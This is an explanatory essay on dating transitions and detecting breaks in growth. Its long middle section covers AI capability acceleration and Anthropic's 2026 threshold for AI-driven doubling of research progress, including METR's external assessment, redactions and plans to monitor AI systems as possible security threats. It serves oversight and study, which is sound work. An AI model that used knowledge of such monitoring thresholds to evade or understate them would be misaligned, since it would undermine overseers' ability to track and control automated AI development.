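The choice of scale can also create a false break. If a quantity doubles every year, its raw numbers curve upwards, and a search through them will find a break even though the growth rate has never changed. Economists usually avoid this by working with percentage growth, which is constant in this case, or with logarithms, which form a straight line.

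### English productivity and the year 1600

On the traditional view, economic growth began with the industrial revolution, around 1800. In the 1980s Nick Crafts and Knick Harley lowered the estimates of British growth during that period, and in doing so they pushed the start back. The reason is arithmetical. Suppose that income per person in 1830 was 100. If it had grown by 1% a year since 1760, it started at 50. If it had grown by only 0.5% a year, it started at 71, and Britain must already have become fairly rich before most of the new machines arrived. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

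Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, looked for the start in productivity, the part of output that the quantities of land, labour and capital don't explain. England has no output statistics for the Middle Ages, so they worked from wages and population. In the simplest version of their model, land is fixed and each additional worker adds less than the last:

log wage = constant − α · log population + log productivity

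The number α measures how much wages fall when population grows. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated it partly from the Black Death, which killed so many people that the survivors' wages rose. Once α is known, any change in wages that population can't explain counts as a change in productivity.

In 1630 England had almost exactly the same population and real wages as in 1300, which implies little productivity growth in between. After 1630, wages were higher than the earlier relationship between population and wages would predict. The full estimates put productivity growth at zero from 1250 to 1590, about 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860.

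The start date of 1600 is the same in the first draft, whose abstract is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), and in the version that Bouscasse and colleagues published in 2025. The date of the second break, when growth accelerated, changed from 1810 in the first draft to 1770 in their 2023 draft, then back to 1810 in the 2024 revision. The size of this break depends on how the model treats land. Steam power made land less important to production because coal replaced fuel and fodder that people had to grow. A model that ignores this change shows a much larger jump in productivity in 1810.

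Other series lead to different answers. Gregory Clark's estimates imply that English productivity was no higher in the middle of the nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it was 96% higher in 1850 than in 1500. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues find that income per person grew slowly from 1270 onwards. Patrick Wallis and colleagues find that the share of workers in farming began its long fall around 1600, which supports that date.

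Even if productivity growth did start in 1600, few people would call that the start of the industrial revolution. At 2% per decade, productivity takes 350 years to double. The date is more useful as evidence about causes. Some economists credit the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which limited the power of the English crown, but it came almost a century too late to have started the growth. The date can't be used to choose among earlier candidates, such as the Reformation, printing and the expansion of trade.

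### How long a break takes to detect

Bouscasse and colleagues had more than two centuries of data from after the break, but people living through a transition have to notice it as the figures come in.

Suppose that yearly growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of s percentage points, independently from one year to the next, and that everyone knows the old average. Growth then rises by d points. After n years, the average of the new readings has a standard error of s/√n. A common rule accepts that something has changed once this average is two standard errors above the old one. With a typical run of luck, that happens when

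d = 2s/√n, so n = (2s/d)²

The table shows the delay when s is 2 points.

| Rise in yearly growth | Years to detect it |
|---|---|
| 0.2 points, as in English productivity after 1600 | 400 |
| 1 point | 16 |
| 3 points | About 2 |
| 27 points, from 3% to 30% | Less than 1 |

Even with yearly figures, nobody alive in 1650 could have detected the English break, because the figures would have been too noisy. Growth of 30% a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, would be obvious almost at once. The noise also makes the Minneapolis Fed's slow verdict look more reasonable. With the same noise, a 25-year average has a standard error of 0.4 points, so growth of 1% is two and a half standard errors above zero.

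These delays are underestimates. After 16 years, a one-point rise has only about an even chance of having passed the test, because random variation is as likely to shrink the measured rise as to enlarge it. Raising that chance to about 98% takes 64 years. The old average is also uncertain. If it comes from only 16 years of earlier data, its error is so large that a one-point rise will typically never reach two standard errors, however long people wait. Booms and recessions last several years, so the readings aren't independent, which lengthens the delay further. A looser rule would give an earlier result but more false alarms.

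The delay is proportional to the square of the noise, so an indicator with half the noise has a quarter of the delay. This is a strong reason to watch an indicator steadier than GDP, provided it still measures the change people care about.

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that should appear before growth takes off. He used "singularity" for a boundary beyond which computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply. In his model, whether this happens depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, such as labour.

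*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, describes one of the simulations. The number of workers stays constant, capital becomes 10% more effective every year, and the elasticity of substitution between workers and capital is 1.25. When this elasticity is above 1, firms can replace workers with machines easily enough that capital owners' share of income grows as machines improve.

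This can speed up growth without any change in the pace of innovation. If the number of machines is also held fixed, output grows each year by 10% times capital's share of income, which is 3.3% with a share of one third and 9% with a share of 90%. Capital's share takes roughly 150 years to rise from one third to 90%, because the ratio of capital income to labour income grows by only about 1.9% a year (a factor of 1.1 to the power (1.25 − 1)/1.25). Investment in more machines shortens the time. If the elasticity were below 1, capital's share would fall, and the shortage of workers would increasingly limit growth.

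Nordhaus derived six predictions about how the economy should be changing if a singularity were approaching. For example, productivity growth should be increasing, and capital's share should be rising towards 100%. His best estimates went the opposite way on four of the six, and productivity growth was slowing. He concluded that the singularity was "not near". He published a revised version of the work in 2021. A forum post about the work, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, takes "not near" to mean not before 2100.

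Nordhaus named observations that would count against the claim of a singularity, which the executives who announced one in 2026 did not do. He tested only the direction of each trend, so he didn't have to defend a threshold. The date of 2100 is much weaker than the finding that the signs were absent, because it assumes the old trends will continue. The tests also cover only one route, in which capital gradually replaces labour throughout the economy, and could miss an acceleration inside a company that automates its own research. Productivity is also a late indicator. If AI had raised productivity growth by one percentage point in 2023, and the noise were two points, the rise would typically not stand out until 2039.

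### The 2024 break in AI capability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, has looked for a change in the growth rate of AI capability. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes its index, which combines nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. For *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the researchers took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, kept the 17 that had set a new record, and tried 5,000 possible dates for a change in the growth rate.

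The best-fitting date for the bend was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after it, an increase of 85%, which Epoch rounds to 90%. The bent line scored 43.6 on AIC and 47.0 on BIC, against 48.8 and 50.4 for the straight line. These scores imply that the straight line's total squared error was about 1.7 times the bent line's. Epoch also resampled its data at random 2,000 times, and the bent line scored better on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%.

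The evidence therefore supports an acceleration of some size fairly well, but not an exact date. Epoch's 90% range for the date of the break is 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, and its 90% range for the increase in speed is 1.3 to 3.1 times. Epoch links the break to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, but the first one in its data, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out on 12 September 2024, after that range ends. The method may explain the mismatch, because Epoch required the two fitted lines to meet. If capability jumped in September and then grew faster, the steeper line would have to start before the jump.

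Epoch AI's follow-up, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), supports that reading. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted later results. These included a smooth exponential, which the earlier analysis had left out, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date, as a true singularity would. On three of four measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate.

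The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In this test, a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. The other three measures are mostly about mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train their models on the results. There is good evidence that AI began to improve faster at this kind of work, but much weaker evidence for work that is hard to grade, which includes a large part of most jobs.

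The size of the acceleration also depends on Epoch's scale. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where a step from 85 to 100 isn't the same increase in intelligence as a step from 115 to 130. "Ninety per cent faster" means more index points per year, and nobody knows whether each point represents the same amount of ability. The post adds that breaks in two measures might come from a shared fault in how researchers test AI. Smoothly stretching a scale can turn a straight line into a curve but can't produce a sharp corner, although with 17 readings a corner is hard to distinguish from a gentle curve.

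A transition has to be a lasting change, and even a real break in the growth rate may not last. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take people. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, this length grew about threefold a year before 2024 and has grown about tenfold a year since. The same post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. This is because companies have been rapidly increasing the computing power they use for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewarded attempts, and they can't keep up that pace once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of their budgets.

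People soon asked whether another break had followed. In early 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos seemed to show six months of progress in about two months on Anthropic's own version of the index, while outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch's version. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judged that it was too early to tell, since a single reading hardly changes a trend. He thought a fluke or an unusually large training run explained Mythos's result better than AI speeding up its own development.

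Todd also looked at the revenue of the leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth would have sped up even if neither company's growth rate had changed, because Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total. National growth speeds up in the same way when a small modern industry expands. To tell the explanations apart, Todd proposed watching whether the next one or two big models were also above the trend. METR later tried to measure the speed of research more directly, and in November 2026 it estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had about doubled, according to Globaia.

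## Applying a start threshold: doubled AI progress at Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's self-imposed rules for managing risks from its models, made a doubling of AI progress a threshold before METR estimated that one had happened. In 2026 Anthropic and METR applied the threshold several times and reached different conclusions. Some of the differences came from new data, and others from wording that allows more than one calculation.

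### What the policy requires

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold. Anthropic could build a model able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress could double. Under the policy, doubling means that one year brings the progress "one would see in two years at baseline". The arguments in 2026 were mostly about this second route, which has six parts.

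| Part | What the policy requires | Question for anyone applying it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Progress in AI capabilities | Which index should measure it? |
| Baseline | Both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without that help | Which earlier years count? |
| Factor | Two | How sure must Anthropic be that the factor has reached two? |
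| Attribution | Automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling | How much is substantial? |
| Duration | One year brings two years' worth of progress, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration | Must the faster pace already have lasted a year? |
| Evidence | Anthropic will "observe or expect" the doubling | What makes an expectation strong enough? |

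Anthropic's most dramatic figures do not count toward the threshold because they do not measure how fast its models improve. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that in the three months to the end of September, the company's engineers each added more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. The policy explicitly distinguishes doubled progress from doubled productivity.

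Faster coding speeds up only part of a researcher's job. If coding took half of a researcher's time and AI made it 45 times as fast, the same work would still take 51% as long as before, and output would not quite double. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the real gain from an earlier figure, an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's contributors merged per day. In every economic model he tried, coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, provided that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. Even if he is right, progress may not have doubled, because experiments and training runs also take computing power and time.

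### The verdicts from August to November

Anthropic's earlier evidence was weaker. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the size and framing of a staff survey, and to an argument that left out how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. The doubling route is meant to detect that kind of speed-up. By August, Anthropic was checking whether the pace of progress had doubled, and the verdicts then changed quickly.

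| Date in 2026 | Document | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Autumn | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |
| 2 November | First amendment to Anthropic's prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | About 1.9 times |
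| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though that is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic has met the threshold |

Zvi Mowshowitz gives the figures from the Opus and Haiku system cards in his newsletter, thezvi. A system card is the technical report a company publishes with a model. Zinner quotes the August report, the Mythos system card and the prospectus, which describes the company to people who may buy its shares.

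The numbers in the table are not good evidence of a smooth rise. METR also saw the private version of the August report, and calculated from its figures that progress had already accelerated by a factor of 1.97. That is higher than the estimates in either of the next two system cards, and slightly higher than METR's own November estimate. These estimates differ by much less than their uncertainty, and they don't all come from the same data.

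The private figures led METR to say in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold. Yet most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not. The two statements are compatible, because something can be plausible without being likely, but whether the threshold counts as met then depends on how much confidence is required. "Plausible" may be enough for an early warning, which is how METR describes this threshold, but it isn't enough for a claim that AI progress has doubled.

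METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But it thought the public version of the report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

### METR's measurement

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's researchers worked with Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, internal surveys, and records of Anthropic's spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

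The public result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), relies most visibly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about 23 months of progress, at the earlier pace, in a year. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because it includes unreleased models, three of which Anthropic had finished training between July and October.

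On the central estimate, Anthropic misses the threshold by about a month of progress. No index can measure AI capability that finely, and the interval extends well to either side of two. If the errors are distributed roughly as the interval suggests, the chance that the true factor is at least two is about 40%. (A confidence interval isn't strictly a statement about chances, so this is only a rough guide.)

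That calculation covers only statistical error. METR's overall judgement is less certain, and it would not be surprised if the true factor was closer to 1.3 or 3. The index may exaggerate the real improvement because it consists of tasks that are easy to check. Progress from 2023 to 2025, the baseline period, may also have been unusually slow. This matters because Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress before AI helped significantly. If an earlier period was 20% faster than METR's baseline, the factor would drop from 1.9 to about 1.6. METR also notes that the factor could prove too low, since progress could speed up further as AI automates more of the research.

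A yearly average can also differ from the current pace. If progress accelerated steadily from the old rate starting in October 2025, an average of 1.9 times that rate over the following year would mean a rate of 2.8 times by the end of it. If the rate had instead jumped immediately and stayed level, it would still be 1.9 times the old rate. So a company could have doubled its current pace without yet having made two years of progress in one year.

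The policy also requires that the trend seem likely to bring further acceleration. METR found no sign that a shortage of data or computing power, or slower improvement in algorithms, would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

#### The redactions

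METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and say which findings depended on the removed material. Much of that material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure which was right.

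Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of applying the policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster. He also promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood relative to its policy.

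His second reason is serious, because a threshold meant to reduce danger shouldn't become a guide to creating it. But it leaves the public with the least informative part of the evidence. While readers can see the index and argue about the baseline, they have to trust METR on why progress sped up, which the attribution condition depends on.

### How much of the doubling was due to AI

Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. METR described this figure as very uncertain and gave no precise interval for it. It was confident that computing power for training had not started to grow faster, which rules out one rival explanation. AI mostly helped people and rarely contributed to the research entirely on its own.

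The figure seems to conflict with Anthropic's August report. In it, the company was fairly confident that factors other than its models had caused the 2025 speed-up, although it believed its models had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. METR also thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. The figure and the report can both be true. Suppose a new training method speeds up progress in 2025 and its benefits run out during 2026, while AI's help grows by the same amount. The pace stays level, but AI goes from accounting for almost none of the increase to accounting for most of it. A claim about what caused a speed-up therefore needs to state the period it covers, just as a growth rate does.

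The implications of the 80% for the threshold depend on which paces are compared. If the old pace is 1, the new pace is 1.9, an increase of 0.9. AI's share of the increase is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and other causes account for the remaining 0.18. AI alone would then have raised the pace to 1.72, and without AI it would have been 1.18.

| Comparison | Factor if the total pace is 1.9 | Factor if the total pace is 1.5 to 2.8 | Total pace needed for a factor of two |
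|---|---|---|---|
| Total pace against the old pace | 1.90 | 1.50 to 2.80 | 2.00 |
| Old pace plus AI's share of the increase, against the old pace | 1.72 | 1.40 to 2.44 | 2.25 |
| Total pace against today's pace without AI | 1.61 | 1.36 to 2.06 | 2.67 |

(The table assumes that AI's share of the increase stays at 80%. If the share were 60%, the middle row would give 1.54 at a total pace of 1.9.)

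Anthropic's name for the threshold, dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, suggests the second or third row. On those readings, the October estimates are clearly short of a doubling, although the interval does not exclude one. But the policy's attribution condition is weaker than the name, since it requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and 80% surely qualifies. We can therefore compare the total pace with the old one, as in the first row, where the estimate of 1.9 is very close to a doubling.

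The choice is harder because the baseline is ambiguous. The pace that Anthropic "would expect" without significant AI contributions could mean the old trend continued into 2026, or it could mean the pace today's staff would achieve with today's chips and methods but without the AI, which is the comparison in the third row. The pace needed to cross the threshold is a third higher under the third-row reading than under the first, even when people agree on the data.

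### Cotra and Naam

When METR published its assessment, it estimated that the pace of AI progress at Anthropic had about doubled, but it listed many doubts. Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, went further after reading the report alongside Anthropic's policy. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, she wrote that "it looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed".

In September the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam had argued the opposite, that he could see no acceleration, in his essay "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?". He wrote it before METR reported on Anthropic's internal models, so he could not have used their scores, whereas Cotra had METR's analysis of them.

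The difference in data could explain much of the disagreement. Mowshowitz thinks progress has obviously sped up, but he concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with the Mythos model and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks that explanation fails once unreleased models are included. Companies use their newest models internally first, so public scores arrive late. During an acceleration, the gap between what insiders and outsiders know widens even if the delay stays the same.

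The choice of index may matter as much as access. The Haiku card had put the acceleration at 1.7 without the newest unreleased models, so some of it was visible on Anthropic's index before METR's report. Todd could not get a clear explanation of how that index differs from Epoch's, but his best guess was that Anthropic's includes more programming and more tasks that a model carries out by itself over many steps, while high scores on Epoch's depend more on mathematics. If progress is accelerating mainly in the work that AI companies do, Anthropic's index would rise faster than Epoch's. Todd would watch Anthropic's because those skills are the ones that could start a feedback loop.

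The acceleration that Epoch AI found in public data in April came from reasoning models, which arrived in 2024. METR compared the past year with a period that began in March 2024, so its baseline already includes most of that acceleration. A sceptic's claim that nothing has sped up since reasoning models arrived is about 2026, so Epoch's result does not refute it.

On this evidence, Naam's conclusion was a reasonable reading of public data but a poor guide to what was happening inside Anthropic. Cotra's is harder to assess. A factor of 1.9, with most of the increase due to AI, is close enough to a doubling to justify acting on her conclusion as an early warning. But her conclusion goes beyond the central estimate if it means that the doubling had already occurred, and she did not say which comparison or level of confidence she was using. Other researchers with detailed knowledge were less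 sure, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's own team.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and amended its prospectus the next day, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) confirms. In the system card, the company did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In the prospectus, it announced that Anthropic had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on what it had observed from its current models.

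Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. A doubled pace can't really be a property of one model, because measuring a pace requires at least two models and the time between them. It makes more sense to ask whether a particular model has crossed the threshold by the other route, replacing all the researchers. Anthropic thought Mythos 5.2 was not close to doing that.

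Cotra and Anthropic both concluded that the threshold had been met. Cotra judged that the acceleration had apparently already happened, while Anthropic based its determination partly on models it had yet to build.

A good argument for allowing this is that a benchmark can only show faster progress after the research behind that progress is finished, so a company that waited for proof would act too late. In its original prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened before.

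An earlier verdict is much harder to test. Anthropic did not state which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen forecasts of how future models would score, but the redactions prevented it from sharing them. Forecasts of acceleration also have a poor record. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. Both underestimated the acceleration, which is a reason to take Anthropic's warning seriously and to want its numbers.

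Anthropic could have written a checkable version without much difficulty. It could have named the baseline years and given a probability that its index would rise at least twice as fast between November 2026 and November 2027 as it did in those years. It could have published this forecast while keeping its reasons confidential.

The verdict did not trigger an automatic halt. Anthropic wrote that it was "evaluating the implications". Its policy includes plans to record all critical AI development work and to use AI to look for security threats from staff and from the AI systems themselves. The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

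On 30 November Amodei announced in a blog post that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post. Anthropic had also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that AI could not yet build its own successors without people.

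These measures make the November verdict harder to check later. If progress would have run at 2.2 times the old pace, but a delay stopped it completely for six weeks of the year, the measured figure would be about 1.95. An observer would then conclude that progress had not doubled, even though the forecast was right about what would have happened without the delay. A real delay would lower the figure by less, because researchers keep working while a training run is on hold. To judge the forecast fairly, an observer would still need to know what Anthropic expected in November and how much it later slowed down on purpose.

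## Using a single event to mark the start of a process

A marker event is a single dated event used to mark the start or end of a gradual process, as the fall of Constantinople in 1453 is often used to mark the end of the Middle Ages. Everyone who uses the event gets the same date, without making an estimate or waiting for a trend to show up in the figures. Anthropic's threshold, by contrast, depends on an estimate that could be wrong by several months of progress in either direction.

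The event need not have caused the change, however, and its date may be a poor guide to when the change reached a particular place. A farmer in Norway, for example, noticed nothing new in 1453. Similarly, signing the lease doesn't move any of the family's belongings, but it is a convenient marker for their move because it leaves a dated document.

### The proposed Anthropocene epoch

Geologists have unusually strict rules for marking the start of a unit of the Earth's history, such as an epoch. The current epoch, the Holocene, began about 11,700 years ago as the last ice age ended. To define a new unit, geologists have to fix its lower boundary at one point in one layer at one place in the world. They call this point a golden spike. The layer can be rock, ice or mud, and the Holocene's golden spike is in an ice core from Greenland. The layer must contain a signal that geologists can also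 find on other continents, so that they can match layers there to it. The boundary then has the same date everywhere, even though the ice retreated earlier in some regions than in others.

The Anthropocene would have been a new epoch defined by humanity's effect on the planet. Hunt's *Proposal to mark a new chapter in Earth’s history rejected, scientists say* reports that the search for a site took 15 years. In July 2023 the working group chose Crawford Lake in Ontario, where the sediment forms a separate layer each year, which researchers can count like tree rings. The group wanted the epoch to start in 1952, when plutonium from hydrogen-bomb tests began to rise sharply in the mud. Institut Botànic de Barcelona's *The proposal for the ‘Anthropocene’ as a new geological epoch* adds that the markers included fly ash from burning fossil fuels, and that the date coincided with the Great Acceleration,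 the steep growth of population, industry and energy use after the Second World War.

Plutonium caused almost none of that growth. It was useful as a marker because it fell all over the world within a few years and hardly occurs in nature. Eos reports that scientists think plastics could have worked just as well.

In early March 2024 the Subcommission on Quaternary Stratigraphy, the committee responsible for the last 2.6 million years of the time scale, rejected the proposal. Twelve members voted against it, four for it, and two abstained, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

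Opponents objected mainly to the date. By 1952, people had been clearing forests and farming for thousands of years and burning coal in factories for well over a century, and the proposal would have left all of that in the Holocene. Opponents also thought that about 70 years was too short for an epoch. Even the Holocene, which is very short by geological standards, has lasted more than 160 times as long.

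The golden-spike rule helped to produce the late date. Farming reached different continents thousands of years apart, so no single layer could record its arrival worldwide. A signal that appears everywhere at about the same time is much easier to find once the change is global. In other transitions too, an event that the whole world can recognise will probably come late in the process whose start it is supposed to mark.

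Some of the opponents proposed calling the Anthropocene an "event" instead. In geology, an event can be a very long process, such as the Great Oxidation Event, in which oxygen built up in the atmosphere over many millions of years. An event needs no golden spike and can start at different times in different places, so the Anthropocene could include early farming as well as nuclear tests. But it would then have no common start date. Two researchers comparing the world before and after it began would each have to choose a starting point, and their results might differ for that reason alone.

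The voting procedure was also controversial. Hill Heat's *Scientific Leaders* (2024) reports that the subcommission's chair and one of its vice-chairs declared the vote "null and void" because it had broken the statutes of the subcommission's parent body, the International Commission on Stratigraphy. Members of the working group complained of procedural irregularities and a lack of scientific counter-arguments, according to the University of Vienna's *Statement on the IUGS Anthropocene Decision*. On 20 March the International Union of Geological Sciences, which oversees both bodies, approved the result (IUGS (2024)).

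The union rejected the Anthropocene as a formal unit of time, but it expects people to go on using the word. A geologist could accept every measurement from Crawford Lake and still vote against an epoch that starts in 1952. The Vienna statement therefore goes too far when it accuses the leading geological bodies of negating the evidence for human impact.

### Founding events for technological revolutions

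Economic historians use several sets of markers because they have no committee to approve one. Carlota Perez (2009), in *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms*, counts five technological revolutions since the 1770s. She defines a revolution as a group of closely linked new technologies that can transform the rest of the economy. Each begins with a "big bang", a breakthrough that opens a large new field of profitable innovation.

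The economist Andrew Tylecote studied the same revolutions but dated them differently. *Technological Revolutions* (Perez and Murray Leach, 2022) reports his dates, and the table compares them with Perez's events.

| Revolution | Perez's founding event | Tylecote's start | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | 1771: Arkwright's mill opens in Cromford, England | 1780 | 9 years |
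| Steam and railways | 1829: test of the locomotive *Rocket* for the Liverpool–Manchester railway | 1850 | 21 years |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | 1875: Carnegie's steel plant opens in Pittsburgh | 1896 | 21 years |
| Oil, cars and mass production | 1908: the first Model T leaves Ford's Detroit plant | 1945 | 37 years |
| Information and telecommunications | 1971: Intel announces its microprocessor in California | None given | |

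Tylecote and Perez largely agree about the order of events in each revolution but disagree about which stage to call the start. Tylecote starts a revolution when the economy begins to grow strongly. Perez starts it when the technology first appears, which in her account is followed by decades of speculation, a crash and only then a "golden age" of widely shared growth. Apart from the first, Tylecote's dates fall almost exactly at the beginning of Perez's golden ages.

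Perez and Murray Leach conclude that nobody can judge such schemes correct or incorrect, because they are theories built to answer different questions. This is less true of the claims that come with a marker than of the choice of marker itself. Perez's scheme implies that a golden age can follow the crashes of the computing era if governments help to bring it about. That prediction could turn out to be wrong, but it has no deadline, because a chart that Perez and Murray Leach reproduce from her 2016 work dates the present turning point "2008–20??".

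Perez's events are also local. Arkwright's mill marks the start of the first revolution in Britain in 1771, but industrialisation in Japan began about a century later. Perez lists the core countries of each revolution separately from the regions it later spread to.

Such a scheme also determines which later changes can count as a new start. When Wladawsky-Berger (2024) asked Perez whether AI had begun a sixth revolution, she replied that it continues the fifth, which began with the microprocessor. On her account, no AI model marks the start of a revolution as the events of 1829 and 1908 did. This follows from how she groups technologies, so AI could meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI and still belong to her fifth revolution.

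### Checking an event against a threshold

In *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) also had to date the start of the electricity and computing eras in the United States. They chose the opening of the hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls in 1894 and Intel's 4004 microprocessor in 1971, but acknowledged that neither choice was obvious. Thomas Edison had invented his light bulb in 1879 and opened a large power station in New York in 1882. A mainframe computer had predicted the winner of the 1952 presidential election. Using the light bulb and the election prediction instead would start the electricity era 15 years earlier and the computing era 19 years earlier.

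To settle the matter, they added a threshold. An era starts when the technology reaches a 1% share in the median sector, the middle one when all sectors are ranked by how much they use it. They measured electricity by its share of horsepower in 15 manufacturing industries, and computing by the share of computer equipment and software in the capital of 62 sectors.

The electricity figures are about ten years apart, so Jovanovic and Rousseau drew a straight line between them. Suppose the median industry got 0.4% of its power from electricity in 1890 and 1.9% in 1900. The share then rises by 0.15 points a year and reaches the 1% threshold in 1894. A threshold of 1.6% would move the start to 1898.

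They found that 1% matched 1894 for electricity and then applied it to computing, where it gave 1971, but they did not claim that 1% was the right figure. The match with Niagara Falls is weak support for that event because they could have picked another percentage if 1% had given a different year. The match with the microprocessor is more impressive, but it must be partly luck, because a chip announced in 1971 could not have spread through half of American industry in the same year. The measure also counts mainframes and other older machines, and these brought the median sector to 1%.

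The median also hides large differences between sectors. The leading users of computers had passed 5% by 1975, while some sectors did not adopt them substantially until after 1985. Electricity spread through manufacturing much more evenly, so a single date describes its arrival better. But 1894 is still a poor guide to when the economy benefited, because productivity growth fell as electrification began and picked up only after 1915. A date based on growth would be at least two decades later.

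### Averaging several events

A reader of Toby Ord's essay on AI timelines suggested another way to reduce the dependence on one event. Historians sometimes date the end of an era by events in several areas of life, and the years could be averaged. For the end of the Middle Ages, the reader listed the fall of Constantinople (1453), the Gutenberg Bible (1455), Columbus's first voyage (1492) and Martin Luther's 95 theses (1517). The average is

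(1453 + 1455 + 1492 + 1517) / 4 = 1479.25

or about 1480. The result depends heavily on the list.

| Events included | Average year |
|---|---|
| All four | 1479 |
| Without Constantinople | 1488 |
| Without the Gutenberg Bible | 1487 |
| Without Columbus | 1475 |
| Without Luther | 1467 |
| All four and the Black Death's arrival in England (1348) | 1453 |
| All four and Copernicus's book on the motion of the planets (1543) | 1492 |

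If n events have an average date of m, adding another from year x moves the average by (x − m)/(n + 1) years. The Black Death came 131 years before the average of the four, so adding it moves the average back by 131/5, or about 26 years. A longer list makes each addition matter less, but it also gives people more chances to bias the result. Someone who adds three more battles, for example, gives politics more weight than printing or religion without saying so.

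Using the median instead doesn't help much with so few events. The median of the original four is halfway between 1455 and 1492, and adding Copernicus moves it about 18 years, more than it moves the average.

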